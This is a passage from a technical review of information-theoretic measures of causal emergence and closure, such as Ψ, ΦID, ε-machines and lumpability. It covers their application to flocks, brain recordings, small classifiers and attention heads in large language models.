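$$\Delta=\max_j\Big(I(V_t;X_{t'}^j)-\sum_i I(X_t^i;X_{t'}^j)\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\max_j I(V_t;X_{t'}^j).$$

Ψ is how much the feature predicts about its own future, minus how much the individual parts predict about that future. Δ is the same difference for the future of a single part, and Γ is the most that the feature predicts about any single part's future. If Ψ is positive, the feature is emergent. If Δ is positive, the feature exerts downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, the feature is causally decoupled.

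The case of two parts shows why a positive Ψ is sufficient. The feature can't predict more than the two parts do together, so

$$\Psi\le I(X_t^1,X_t^2;V_{t'})-I(X_t^1;V_{t'})-I(X_t^2;V_{t'})=\text{Syn}-\text{Red}.$$

Ψ can therefore be positive only if there is more synergy than redundancy. A positive Ψ isn't necessary for emergence, because a system with synergy may have more redundancy. The problem gets worse with more parts, since if $r$ parts share some information, Ψ subtracts it $r$ times.

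For the bits with preserved parity, the current parity carries 1 bit of information about the next parity and each separate bit carries none, so Ψ is 1 bit. Γ is zero, so the parity also meets the criterion for causal decoupling. If the parity survives each step with a probability of only 0.9, Ψ falls to 0.53 bits. Even all the bits except one, taken together, carry no information about the next parity, so the parity is emergent even by the strictest test.

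In the second system, all $n$ units hold copies of one random bit and keep it from one step to the next. The feature is the shared value. It carries 1 bit about its future, but so does every unit, and

$$\Psi=1-n.$$

A hundred units give a score of −99. Nothing here is emergent, since any one unit predicts as much as the feature does, but the score's size reflects only the number of copies.

Combining the two systems produces a false negative. Each unit now holds a copy of the shared bit and a random bit of its own, and the parity of the random bits persists. The feature, which consists of the shared value and the parity, carries 2 bits about its own future. Each unit carries 1 bit about that future, so Ψ is $2-n$. With ten units Ψ is −8, even though the parity is as emergent as before.

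Ψ also does not detect the effect in the system in which the parity sets the first bit. The other bits are random at the next step, so the next parity is random too and Ψ is zero. Δ is 1 bit, so it detects the effect.

A positive Ψ can arise even when the parts don't interact. Suppose that each of the $n$ bits keeps its value forever and has no influence on the others. Their parity then persists as well, and no single bit reveals it, so Ψ is 1 bit and Γ is zero, exactly as in the system where the bits scramble and only the parity survives. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in a system's behaviour doesn't imply a mechanism in which many parts interact, and they advise anyone who claims such a mechanism to test it by removing parts.

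### Particles, flocks and a monkey's wrist

Rosas and colleagues first tried the criteria on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, called particles, hold together as they move across the grid. Rosas and colleagues placed two particles facing each other on a 15-by-15 grid, varied their types and positions, and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. Their feature recorded which types of particle were present. Its initial value carried 0.99 bits of information about its final value. Ψ was 0.58 bits, so the 225 cells, taken singly, carried about 0.41 bits in total. Γ was only 0.009 bits, and Rosas and colleagues suggest that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells. But the criterion for causal decoupling requires Γ to be exactly zero, which no estimate from data can establish.

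The second test used a standard simulation of ten birds, each of which flies towards the centre of the flock, steers away from its nearest neighbour and aligns its direction with the others. The feature was the centre of the flock. As the experimenters increased the tendency to avoid neighbours, Ψ went from negative to positive and back to negative. Without avoidance, the birds circled a slowly moving centre. The centre was easy to predict, but each bird carried so much of the same information about its future that the sum over the birds exceeded the information the centre itself carried. Strong avoidance scattered the birds, so the centre was hard to predict.

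The third test used recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of a macaque's brain while the animal reached for things. Rosas and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate the monkey's wrist position from the electrodes and used its output as the feature. They didn't use the actual wrist position because it doesn't supervene on the activity at the 64 electrodes, and a signal unrelated to the parts can have a positive Ψ merely by predicting itself. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 bits and Γ was 0.049 bits. Ψ stayed positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds.

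A positive Ψ alone is weak evidence of collective behavior. If 64 independent Gaussian signals each have a correlation of 0.99 between one moment and the next, and the feature is their sum, the sum carries 2.8 bits about its own future and the separate signals carry 0.7 bits about it in total. Ψ is then 2.1 bits, even though the signals don't interact. A control experiment is more informative. Rosas and colleagues trained the same decoder on wrist positions shuffled in time, and its output had a significantly lower Ψ. The real decoder's higher Ψ therefore reflects something in the recordings beyond the smoothness that any such combination of signals would inherit. Rosas and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept.

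All three tests required someone to propose the feature. McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, instead offer a method that searches the data for emergent features.

### Following information from past to future

PID allows several sources but only one target, so it can't distinguish downward causation from decoupling. To distinguish them, Rosas and colleagues used integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which tracks how information changes from one kind to another over time. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of ΦID.

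Information in a system of two parts may be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second or synergistic. It can take any of these four forms now and any of them at the next step, which makes 16 combinations. For instance, if both parts hold the same bit now and only the first holds it later, redundant information has become unique. Mutual information and PID provide 15 equations for the 16 amounts, so researchers again have to choose one more. Mediano and colleagues get it by extending the MMI rule.

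They compared three systems that start from two random bits:

| System | What happens next | Path of the 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The second unit takes the first unit's value; the first becomes random | Unique to unique |
| Downward XOR | The first unit takes the parity of both; the second becomes random | Synergistic to unique |
| Preserved parity | Both become random but keep their parity | Synergistic to synergistic |

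A common formula for integrated information takes the information the whole system's present state gives about its future and subtracts the information each part's present state gives about that part's own future. The result is 1 bit for all three systems, although in the first one a single unit just passes its value to another.

ΦID also corrects a familiar kind of double counting. If two units hold copies of the same persistent bit, each stores 1 bit, and the 2-bit sum exceeds what the whole system carries from one moment to the next. ΦID counts that bit once, as redundant information.

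In these terms, a system's emergence capacity is the sum of the synergy that ends up in individual parts, which measures downward causation, and the synergy that persists as synergy, which measures decoupling. ΦID also includes the reverse of downward causation, in which information from individual parts becomes a property of the whole. Mediano and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had reported this or persistent synergy before.

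### The corrected scores of 2026

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, deal with the redundancy that Ψ subtracts too often. Information that all $n$ parts share appears $n$ times in the sum, which is $n-1$ times too many. Their first correction adds it back:

$$\Psi^{(1,1)}=\Psi+(n-1)\,\text{Red}(X_t^1,\dots,X_t^n;V_{t'}).$$

This raises the score from $1-n$ to 0 for the copied bit, and from $2-n$ to 1 for the system with both a copied bit and a parity. Further corrections account for information that smaller groups share, and the complete series gives the synergy itself.

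Sas and colleagues repeated the flock simulation with its original settings. They also analysed films of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, using the centre of the school as the feature.

| | Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock, medium avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Flock, high avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Fish schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

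The correction changes the findings for both the rigid flock and the fish. With the full series of corrections, the rigid flock scored highest, so emergence no longer peaked at medium avoidance as it had in the 2020 results. Sas and colleagues want to see more settings before drawing firm conclusions.

Unlike Ψ, the corrected score depends on a definition of redundancy, and they used MMI. In the rigid flock, the correction of 2.05 bits is nine times a shared amount of about 0.23 bits. If another definition had given a third less redundancy, the average score would have stayed just below zero. MMI can also make the score indicate emergence where there is none. For example, if ten independent units each keep their own random bit and the feature is the list of all ten values, Ψ is zero, because the feature predicts 10 bits and the units predict 1 bit each. MMI treats the units as sharing 1 bit,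 since each predicts that much, so the corrected score becomes 9 bits.

There is also no independent standard for judging whether the new scores are improvements for real animals. Sas and colleagues expected the fish to show emergence because the schools looked much like the simulated flock at medium avoidance, and they interpreted the uncorrected result of zero as a failure to detect it.

### Grouping as a conversion of information

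In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Thomas Varley and Hoel accept that a coarse-grained description can't contain more mutual information than the detailed one, but argue that it can contain more synergistic information. Their measure, the synergy bias, runs from 0 if all the information is redundant to 1 if it is all synergistic.

Varley and Hoel's first example is an XOR gate built from three simpler gates. Treating the circuit as one XOR gate reduces the mutual information from 2.5 bits to 1 and raises the synergy bias from 0.52 to 0.83. The loss of redundant information alone might explain that rise, so they constructed cases in which the total mutual information stays the same. They generated 200 random systems of three binary elements, then made each one more detailed by splitting an element into two with the same function. The three-element description had a higher synergy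 bias in all 200 cases. They conclude that grouping had converted redundant information into synergistic information.

In another 185 systems, which were almost deterministic, grouping often lowered the synergy bias instead, typically where the coarse description was already mostly redundant. The method also builds the detailed systems by duplicating functions, which is an obvious way to introduce redundancy. The experiment shows that conversion can happen, but not how common it is in systems whose fine detail arose some other way.

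Varley and Hoel then extend the idea to effective information (EI). They propose that a macro description with higher EI has converted uncertainty about what the system does next into information about causes. This uses "conversion" more loosely, because a gain in EI also depends on changing the intervention distribution, while the 200 comparisons kept total mutual information fixed.

### Rival definitions of redundancy

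Riedl and Rosas apply an alternative to MMI to the AND gate. It defines synergy as the most information one can disclose about the output without revealing either input. The best such disclosure is whether the two inputs differ, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy, compared with 0.5 bits under MMI. Researchers have proposed many other definitions, and some of the properties they want from a definition contradict each other.

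The definitions can also disagree about whether a system has any emergent feature. Suppose two independent units each keep their own random bit. Each unit predicts 1 bit of the next joint state, and together they predict 2. The natural reading is that each has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. MMI and the definition that Varley and Hoel used instead give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though neither unit's value carries information about the other's. By the main theorem, the system therefore has an emergent feature under those two definitions but not under the natural reading.

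Rosas and colleagues reply that Ψ, Δ and Γ use only mutual information and hold for any decomposition with a few basic properties. But those properties rule out the natural reading. Ψ is 1 bit for the parity of the two independent units, so any decomposition the proof covers must assign some synergy to this system, and the natural reading assigns none.

Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting results under two definitions from different families, and note that many definitions agree in practical cases. Varley and Hoel likewise found no accepted standard and chose a definition that never gives negative amounts.

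### What counts as a part

Three bits have eight states, four with even parity and four with odd. If parity persists and everything else is random, this is the system with two groups of four from the previous section. It shows no emergence under Hoel's first theory, but under his second, CP rises from 1/3 to 1. Rosas and colleagues' Ψ is 1 bit.

The third result depends on how the states are labelled. If we describe the same eight states with three different bits, the first of which records the group, that bit predicts its own future perfectly and the other two are random. One part now carries all the predictive information, so Ψ and the emergence capacity both drop to zero, although the transition matrix is the same. Hoel's scores don't change, since they depend on the states and not on the parts that make them up.

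*Reconciling emergences* acknowledges this and says that emergence is always relative to a choice of parts. It suggests that a system with synergy under every reasonable choice might show a stronger kind of emergence, but leaves the idea for future work. The difficulty is serious for brain recordings. Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of sources, so the parts in the analysis may not correspond to anything separate in the brain.

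### Data or causes?

Hoel's case for interventions raises a more basic objection, that mutual information describes data and doesn't reveal causes. Mutual information missed causes in the loop of copying units from *Consilience in Causation*, described in the previous section.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a hidden unit permanently holds one random bit, and at every step it sets the visible bits to a random string whose parity equals that bit. Recordings of the visible bits look the same as those from the first toy system, and Ψ is 1 bit. But the visible bits have no effect on one another or on their own future. If an experimenter flipped one, the old parity would return at the next step, whereas in the first system the new parity would persist.

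Rosas and colleagues anticipated the objection. They say that the formulas work whether an investigator obtains the probabilities by observing a system or by intervening on it. With observed data, "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another, as in the statistical tests Clive Granger developed for economics. They assume that the investigator has measured every relevant variable, which rules out the hidden unit, but they admit that this assumption often fails in experiments.

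Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's approach counts transitions the system may never make. This resembles Eberhardt and Lee's point about potential emergence. Rosas and colleagues add that the counted transitions can differ greatly from the actual ones in a system that settles into one of several separate patterns of activity. Both frameworks need interventions to support a claim about what would happen if someone changed the system.

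### The case for a common vocabulary in AI

In a position paper published in October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for several different things, including interactions between a model's components, groups of agents that outperform a single agent, and people who do better with an AI system than without one. They propose counting behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They say this criterion, unlike claims about emergent abilities, doesn't depend on how performance is scored.

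The criterion does depend on other choices, which Riedl and Rosas list as the parts, the target, the prediction interval, and the definition of redundancy. They ask researchers to state each choice, try at least one alternative, and compare the result with data in which any real interaction has been destroyed. They also warn that a positive Ψ is weak evidence of synergy when the parts' total contribution is close to zero, since the feature may just predict itself well. The preserved parity also has a positive Ψ and a near-zero contribution from its parts, but its synergy is real, so Ψ alone can't distinguish synergy from mere self-prediction.

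The proposed criterion is also easy to meet. The staircase light meets it, because neither switch alone predicts whether the lamp is on. Synergy is therefore more useful for ruling out claims of emergence than for identifying the remarkable cases.

Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that simpler measures would do by presenting PID mainly as a vocabulary for saying what those measures capture, not as a replacement for them. One such measure is the O-information, which is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when the reverse is true. They concede that neural networks, groups of agents and human–AI teams work by very different mechanisms, and say that the value of a common framework depends on whether its predictions succeed.

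One of those predictions concerns grokking, in which a neural network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right. Riedl and Rosas expect the O-information of the network's internal activity to switch from positive to negative when this happens. If the O-information instead drifts smoothly as the network learns its training examples, the prediction is wrong.

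## Whether a higher level can be predicted from itself alone

When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Software in the natural world* to introduce a different test of a macro description. They call a macro level closed if knowing the microstates as well as the macrostate's history would not improve predictions of the macrostate's future. They compare a closed level to software, which follows its own rules on many kinds of hardware.

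The test for closure is stricter than the one in *Reconciling emergences*, which compares a feature of the whole with single parts. A closed description has to predict its own future as well as the complete microstate does.

### The smallest model that predicts as well as the full history

The method comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies how much of its past a process has to store in order to produce its future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Writing $X_{\le t}$ for the history up to time $t$ and $X_{>t}$ for everything afterwards,

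$$x_{\le t}\sim x'_{\le t}\quad\text{if}\quad P(X_{>t}\mid x_{\le t})=P(X_{>t}\mid x'_{\le t}).$$

A series of fair coin tosses has one causal state, because past tosses make no difference to what comes next. A light that alternates between on and off has two. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of the process. Any grouping of pasts coarser than the causal states predicts the future less well than the full history does.

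A macro process $Z_t=f(X_t)$, where $f$ is a coarse-graining, has an ε-machine of its own, built from macro histories alone. Rosas and colleagues add another model, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups micro histories by what they predict about the macro future:

$$x_{\le t}\sim_\upsilon x'_{\le t}\quad\text{if}\quad P(Z_{>t}\mid x_{\le t})=P(Z_{>t}\mid x'_{\le t}).$$

The υ-machine keeps exactly the micro detail that matters to the macro level. Let $E_t$ be the causal state of the micro process, $E'_t$ the causal state of the macro process, and $U_t$ the state of the υ-machine. The three kinds of closure are then:

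| Kind of closure | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | $I(X_{\le t};Z_{>t}\mid Z_{\le t})=0$ | The micro history adds nothing to a prediction of the macro future |
| Causal | $U_t$ and $E'_t$ correspond one to one | Every micro distinction that matters to the macro future is visible in the macro history |
| Computational | $E'_t=f^*(E_t)$ for some function $f^*$ | Grouping the micro causal states gives the macro causal states |

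### One chain that groups cleanly and one that does not

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one, so a transition matrix describes it completely. Suppose two chains each have the states $a$, $b$ and $c$, and their matrices differ only in the row for $b$. In both, an investigator wants to merge $a$ and $b$ into "low" and call $c$ "high".

| Present state | Next: $a$, $b$, $c$ (first chain) | Next: $a$, $b$, $c$ (second chain) |
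|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| $b$ | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| $c$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |

In the first chain, $a$ and $b$ have different rows, but both lead to "high" with probability 0.1. If we know that the system is "low", learning whether it is in $a$ or $b$ doesn't change the prediction. Rosas and colleagues show that for any three-state chain grouped in this way, closure reduces to the condition $P(c\mid a)=P(c\mid b)$.

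At the chain's long-run frequencies, the present macrostate and the present microstate each carry 0.24 bits about the next macrostate. The microstate also carries 0.10 bits about which of $a$ and $b$ comes next, so it carries 0.34 bits in total about the next microstate. Rosas and colleagues interpret such a split as a division of labour, in which the macro level processes one part of the information and the detail below it processes the rest.

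In the second chain, "low" leads to "high" with probability 0.1 from $a$ and 0.4 from $b$. The microstate carries 0.19 bits of information about the next macrostate, while the entire macro history carries only 0.15.

Grouping also makes the macro history harder to summarise. A system that has just dropped from "high" to "low" is twice as likely to be in $b$ as in $a$, so the probability that it returns to "high" at the next step is 0.30. The longer it stays in "low", the more likely it is to be in $a$, so this probability falls to 0.26 after two steps in "low" and continues towards about 0.24. Each length of stay gives a different prediction, so it is a separate causal state. The best predictive model therefore grows from three causal states for the micro process to infinitely many for the grouped one, and computational closure fails too.

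### Which kinds of closure imply which

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, even though the informational condition compares only amounts of information and the causal one compares the structure of two models. They are equivalent because merging pasts with different predictions always loses some information, so a macro history that predicts as well as the micro history must preserve every distinction in the υ-machine.

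Either condition implies computational closure, as long as the macrostate depends only on the present microstate. If two micro histories give the same predictions for the whole system, they also give the same predictions for the macro level. Each state of the υ-machine is therefore a group of micro causal states. Under causal closure, the macro causal states match the υ-machine's states, so they are also groups of micro causal states.

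The converse fails. In one of the paper's examples, states 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4. The macro description groups 1 with 2 as A and 3 with 4 as B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs is indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. The macro process therefore has a single causal state, which is trivially a grouping of the micro causal states, so the description is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the microstate can predict the next macrostate with certainty, since 1 and 3 always lead to A, and 2 and 4 to B. (The paper's text gives 1 and 4, but its matrix gives 1 and 3.) The macro history provides none of this 1 bit of information, so the gap is as large as it can be with two macrostates.

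### Lumpability and dynamical independence

Mathematicians studied a similar property of Markov chains, called lumpability, long before this work. A chain is strongly lumpable for a given grouping if the macro process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. For this to hold, all microstates in a group must have the same total probability of moving to any given group, as in the first three-state chain. A chain is weakly lumpable if the macro process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The coin-like example is only weakly lumpable, because if it starts in state 1 instead of at random, the next macrostate is certain to be A.

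For Markov chains that can reach every state from every other and don't run in a fixed cycle, strong lumpability guarantees informational closure. But a closed macro process need not be a Markov chain, because closure allows predictions to use past macrostates as well as the present one. Rosas and colleagues describe a cycle in which $a$ leads to $b$, $b$ to $c$, $c$ to $d$ and $d$ back to $a$. Grouping the first two states as A and the last two as B gives the sequence A, A, B, B, A, A and so on. The last two macrostates determine the next one, but the present macrostate alone does not, so the grouping is closed without being strongly lumpable.

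This limits what causal closure implies about interventions. An experimenter who sets the cycle to "A" without regard to its history could put it in $a$, which leads to A, or in $b$, which leads to B. Eberhardt and Lee's complaint about ambiguous manipulation therefore still applies here, but would not apply under strong lumpability. Rosas and colleagues add that, as with Ψ, causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the investigator has observed the whole system.

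Strong lumpability also suggests a way to find closed levels. Every process has causal states that form a Markov chain, even if the process itself does not, and the process's closed groupings correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of that chain. Existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings can therefore be used to find closed levels. Estimating the causal states of a large system from data is difficult, however, and Rosas and colleagues leave it for future work. They also note that most groupings are not lumpable.

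Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's theory of dynamical independence, published in 2023, uses informational closure as its only criterion of emergence. Rosas and colleagues, who include Seth, extend the theory because this criterion is too permissive. If part of a system is pure noise that is independent from one moment to the next, a description of that part alone is closed, since no microstate helps predict the noise. Two identical copies of a process also count as two closed levels.

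Comparing ε-machines resolves both cases. The noise has a single causal state, so it does no computation, and the copies have the same ε-machine, so they count as one. Rosas and colleagues use the closed groupings of the micro ε-machine, ordered from fine to coarse, to describe a system's functional organisation.

### Examples from physics and neural models

A gas in two connected chambers illustrates closure without any conserved quantity. In the Ehrenfest model, each step picks one of $n$ molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability $q$. If the first chamber holds $z$ molecules, this count falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. Neither probability depends on which molecules are in the first chamber. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion arrangements but only 41 possible counts, and the count can be simulated exactly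 without tracking individual molecules.

Closure needs the extra check for computation because a level can be closed without computing anything. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update by a fixed rule, rule 150 sets each cell to 1 if an odd number of ones occur among itself and its two neighbours. Each cell counts towards three cells in the next row, so the parity of the whole row (whether its number of ones is odd or even) never changes and stores 1 bit from the starting state. Rule 60 applies the same test to each cell and only one neighbour, so each cell counts twice and the parity after any update is even. Parity is closed under both rules, but under rule 60 it has one causal state and computes nothing.

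Closed levels can also be nested. Suppose a random walker moves through a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. Links inside a community are stronger than links between communities, and all links of the same type are equally strong. The walker's next community depends only on its current community, and the size of its next community depends only on the size of its current one. The 80 nodes therefore reduce to five communities and then to two sizes, and both descriptions are closed.

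Some examples need strong assumptions. For a collection of magnetic spins, Rosas and colleagues find that the total energy is closed if it stays the same when any spins swap places. That symmetry doesn't hold in the familiar grid model, where each spin interacts only with its neighbours. They also cite simulations of refugee movement in which, under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is closed, so a simulation doesn't need to track every person.

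Their neural example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory whose units are on (1) or off (−1). The network stores $m$ patterns $p^1,\dots,p^m$ in the connections between its $n$ units:

$$w_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^m p_i^\mu p_j^\mu.$$

The macro description records how closely the present activity matches each stored pattern:

$$Z_t^\mu=\frac1n\sum_i p_i^\mu X_t^i,$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. Substituting the weights into the total input to unit $j$ gives

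$$h_t^j=\sum_i w_{ij}X_t^i=\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z_t^\mu.$$

Each unit's probability of switching on depends only on its input, so the $m$ matches determine the probabilities for the whole network's next state. Closure requires only that the matches predict their own future, but here they also predict each unit's next state as accurately as the full list of activations does. This follows from how the weights are built and would not hold for arbitrary weights.

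### Measuring how far a grouping falls short

Exact closure is too much to expect of fitted models and noisy data. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* instead measures how far a grouping falls short. One can run the micro dynamics $K_\mu$ for a step and then group the result, or group first and then run the macro dynamics $K_M$. If the two routes always agree, the grouping commutes with the dynamics, a test that Hoel's first theory often fails. The closure defect is the largest disagreement:

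$$\varepsilon=\sup_{x\in A} d\big(\Phi(K_\mu x),\,K_M\Phi(x)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the grouping, $x$ is a starting state or a distribution over states, $A$ is the set of starting points considered, and $d$ is a chosen distance between distributions.

The paper doesn't calculate the defect for any system, but it can be calculated by hand for the three-state chains. Let $d$ be the difference in the probability of "high". The first chain has a defect of 0. In the second, Hoel's averaging gives a 0.25 probability of moving from "low" to "high", while the true probabilities from the two micro states in "low" are 0.1 and 0.4, so the defect is 0.15. No other macro matrix gives a smaller defect.

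The choice of $A$ matters just as much. In the coin-like example, the defect is 0 if $A$ contains only the uniform distribution over the four states, and 0.5 if it contains the individual states. Testing a macro model only on a system's usual behaviour could therefore miss a large error that appears when someone sets the system to a particular state.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* treats a small defect as a condition a macro model should meet, not as evidence of emergence. For emergence, the framework also requires the grouping to be more than a relabelling and to improve some stated property of the description.

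### A faithful summary, or something more?

Hoel objects to closure for a similar reason. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he argues that checking for closure or lumpability identifies valid compressions but doesn't measure what each one adds. In his eight-state example, the last step of the path merges seven states, which gives a faithful description but no gain in CP.

An even simpler grouping merges every state into one. It is closed for every system, because its single macrostate never changes and the next macrostate is therefore always known. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* makes this point about consistency criteria in general, and Rosas and colleagues call the grouping trivial.

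Comparing ε-machines shows that a single macrostate is trivial, since it has one causal state and so does no computation. The comparison doesn't answer Hoel's objection, because the two theories use different criteria for choosing a level. Under the definitions of Rosas and colleagues, the five-state description that Hoel's theory picks in the eight-state example has the same five causal states as the micro level, so it is a shorter way of writing the same computation. The grouping that Hoel dismisses has two causal states and counts as a distinct, nontrivial level.

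A macro history can never predict the macro future better than the micro history does, by the data-processing inequality. Informational closure is the case in which the two predict it equally well. This is a demanding condition, as the second three-state chain shows, and it justifies ignoring the micro detail when predicting the macro level. It doesn't show that the macro level has more causal power than the micro level.

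Predicting the future from a higher level can take less memory. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain in which states $a$ and $b$ each lead to $c$ or $d$ with equal probability, while $c$ and $d$ each lead to $a$ or $b$. The exact state takes 2 bits to store and carries 1 bit about the future. Recording only whether the system is in $\{a, b\}$ or $\{c, d\}$ takes 1 bit and carries the same 1 bit about the future. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* suggests dividing the information about the future by the memory needed to store the state, which gives 0.5 for the four states and 1 for the two pairs.

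## What has been measured in neural networks

A researcher can record every activation in an artificial neural network and set any of them to any value, which nobody can do with a brain. Networks should therefore be good places to test whether a coarse description scores higher than a detailed one on the same measure. But most of the studies below score only one level, and some use "macro" for something other than a coarse-graining.

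### Effective information in small classifiers

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information (EI) in networks during training. One kind of network sorted iris flowers into three species and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other recognised handwritten digits and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. To fit the digit data to this network, the researchers shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 5 by 5 and left out the digits 5 to 9.

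They calculated EI for each pair of neighbouring layers. They set all the units in the earlier layer to random values at once, recorded the resulting values in the later layer, and repeated this ten million times. They then sorted the values into bins, because activations are continuous, and calculated the mutual information between the binned states of the two layers.

These networks contain no randomness, so Marrow and colleagues replaced determinism with a quantity they call sensitivity, which adds up the EI of every connection tested by itself. Degeneracy is the information that disappears because several connections feed the same unit, so that

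$$EI=\text{sensitivity}-\text{degeneracy}.$$

When the receiving unit uses a sigmoid function, which squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1, the EI of a single connection peaks at a weight of $e$, about 2.7. A much larger weight pushes the receiving unit close to 1 for most values of the sending unit, so the receiving unit's value carries little information about the sending unit.

During training, EI changed most when the loss, the error that training reduces, fell most steeply. EI was roughly flat once the networks began to overfit, that is, to improve on the training examples but not on new ones. Marrow and colleagues judged this match by eye, from three training runs per task. The match is less surprising than it looks because they trained the networks with plain gradient descent, in which the loss tends to fall fastest when the weights move fastest. Almost any quantity calculated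 from the weights would therefore change most at those times.

The layers moved further apart in sensitivity and degeneracy in the digit networks than in the iris networks, which fits the idea that a harder task requires layers to specialise. When Marrow and colleagues added unnecessary layers to a digit network, accuracy stayed the same and the extra layers hardly changed in either quantity.

They also subtracted from each layer's EI the information that its single units pass to single units in the next layer. The difference is a rough measure of joint effects, although it can be negative. It was higher in the digit networks.

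Sampling limits these results. Marrow and colleagues found that EI estimates settled by ten million samples in layers of up to six units. The digit network's first layer has 25 units, which have more than 33 million joint states even with only two bins per unit. Ten million samples cannot cover them all, so the EI estimate for that layer is doubtful. The problem is larger in modern language models, where a single layer has thousands of units.

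Marrow and colleagues compared layers with one another and the same layer at different moments in training, but always in terms of single units, so the study has no macro level. Binning is a kind of coarse-graining, but they used it to make the calculation possible and did not look for the set of bins that scored highest. For a single connection, the number of bins changed the size of the EI but not the weight at which it peaked.

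### Synergy between attention heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, including Mediano and Rosas, 2026) applies the integrated information decomposition (ΦID) described earlier to much larger networks, namely language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

These models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. In this study, the parts are the attention heads, except in the DeepSeek model, where they are experts, sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens.

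Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave the models 60 prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. The models answered each prompt with 100 tokens. For each token, the researchers recorded the length of the vector (list of numbers) that each head produced. The length measures how strongly a head responds but not what it contributes, since two vectors of the same length can point in opposite directions.

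Each prompt produced a series of 100 values for every attention head. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much synergy persisted as synergy, and how much redundancy persisted as redundancy, from one token to the next. They averaged each quantity over all pairs that included a given head. They then ranked the heads on each average and subtracted one rank from the other.

In every family, heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core. They note that earlier work found a similar arrangement in the human brain, with redundancy in areas that handle sensation and movement and synergy in areas associated with complex thought. In both the models and the brain, the synergistic links formed a network with short paths between members, while the redundant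 links formed separate clusters.

However, the score only shows where synergy is relatively common within a model. Some heads would score highest even if every head had far more redundancy than synergy, so the result doesn't show that synergy outweighs redundancy anywhere.

It is also unclear which definition of redundancy the study used. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core* gives the formula that Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, but Riedl and Rosas, who review the study, say it used the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule. As the example of two independent units showed, either definition can yield synergy between unrelated parts.

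#### Before and after training

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the pattern across layers comes from the architecture alone by analysing Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from different stages of training. In the earliest snapshots, the scores showed no pattern across the layers. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually and then stabilised, so it depends on training. This doesn't establish that the peak makes a model competent, since many things change as a model learns.

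#### Removing heads and adding noise

The researchers then tested whether the synergistic heads matter by switching them off, starting with the most synergistic. They had the intact model generate an answer and calculated, for each token, how much the damaged model's probabilities differed from the intact model's. Both versions received the same text, so an early difference could not cause later ones. In all four models they tested, switching off heads in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than switching them off in random order.

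Another test added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the attention heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

These interventions go beyond the correlations in the first part of the study, but the comparison groups differ in more than synergy. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, the most redundant are near the two ends, and randomly chosen heads are spread throughout the model. Damage to the middle layers might be worse for reasons unrelated to synergy, for example because the model can't compensate for losing many heads in neighbouring layers. Damaging randomly chosen heads from the middle layers alone would have separated the effect of synergy from that of position.

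#### Training only some of the heads

If synergistic heads matter most, training them should help most. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In each condition they updated only half the model's heads: the more synergistic half, the more redundant half, or a random half. They repeated each condition five times.

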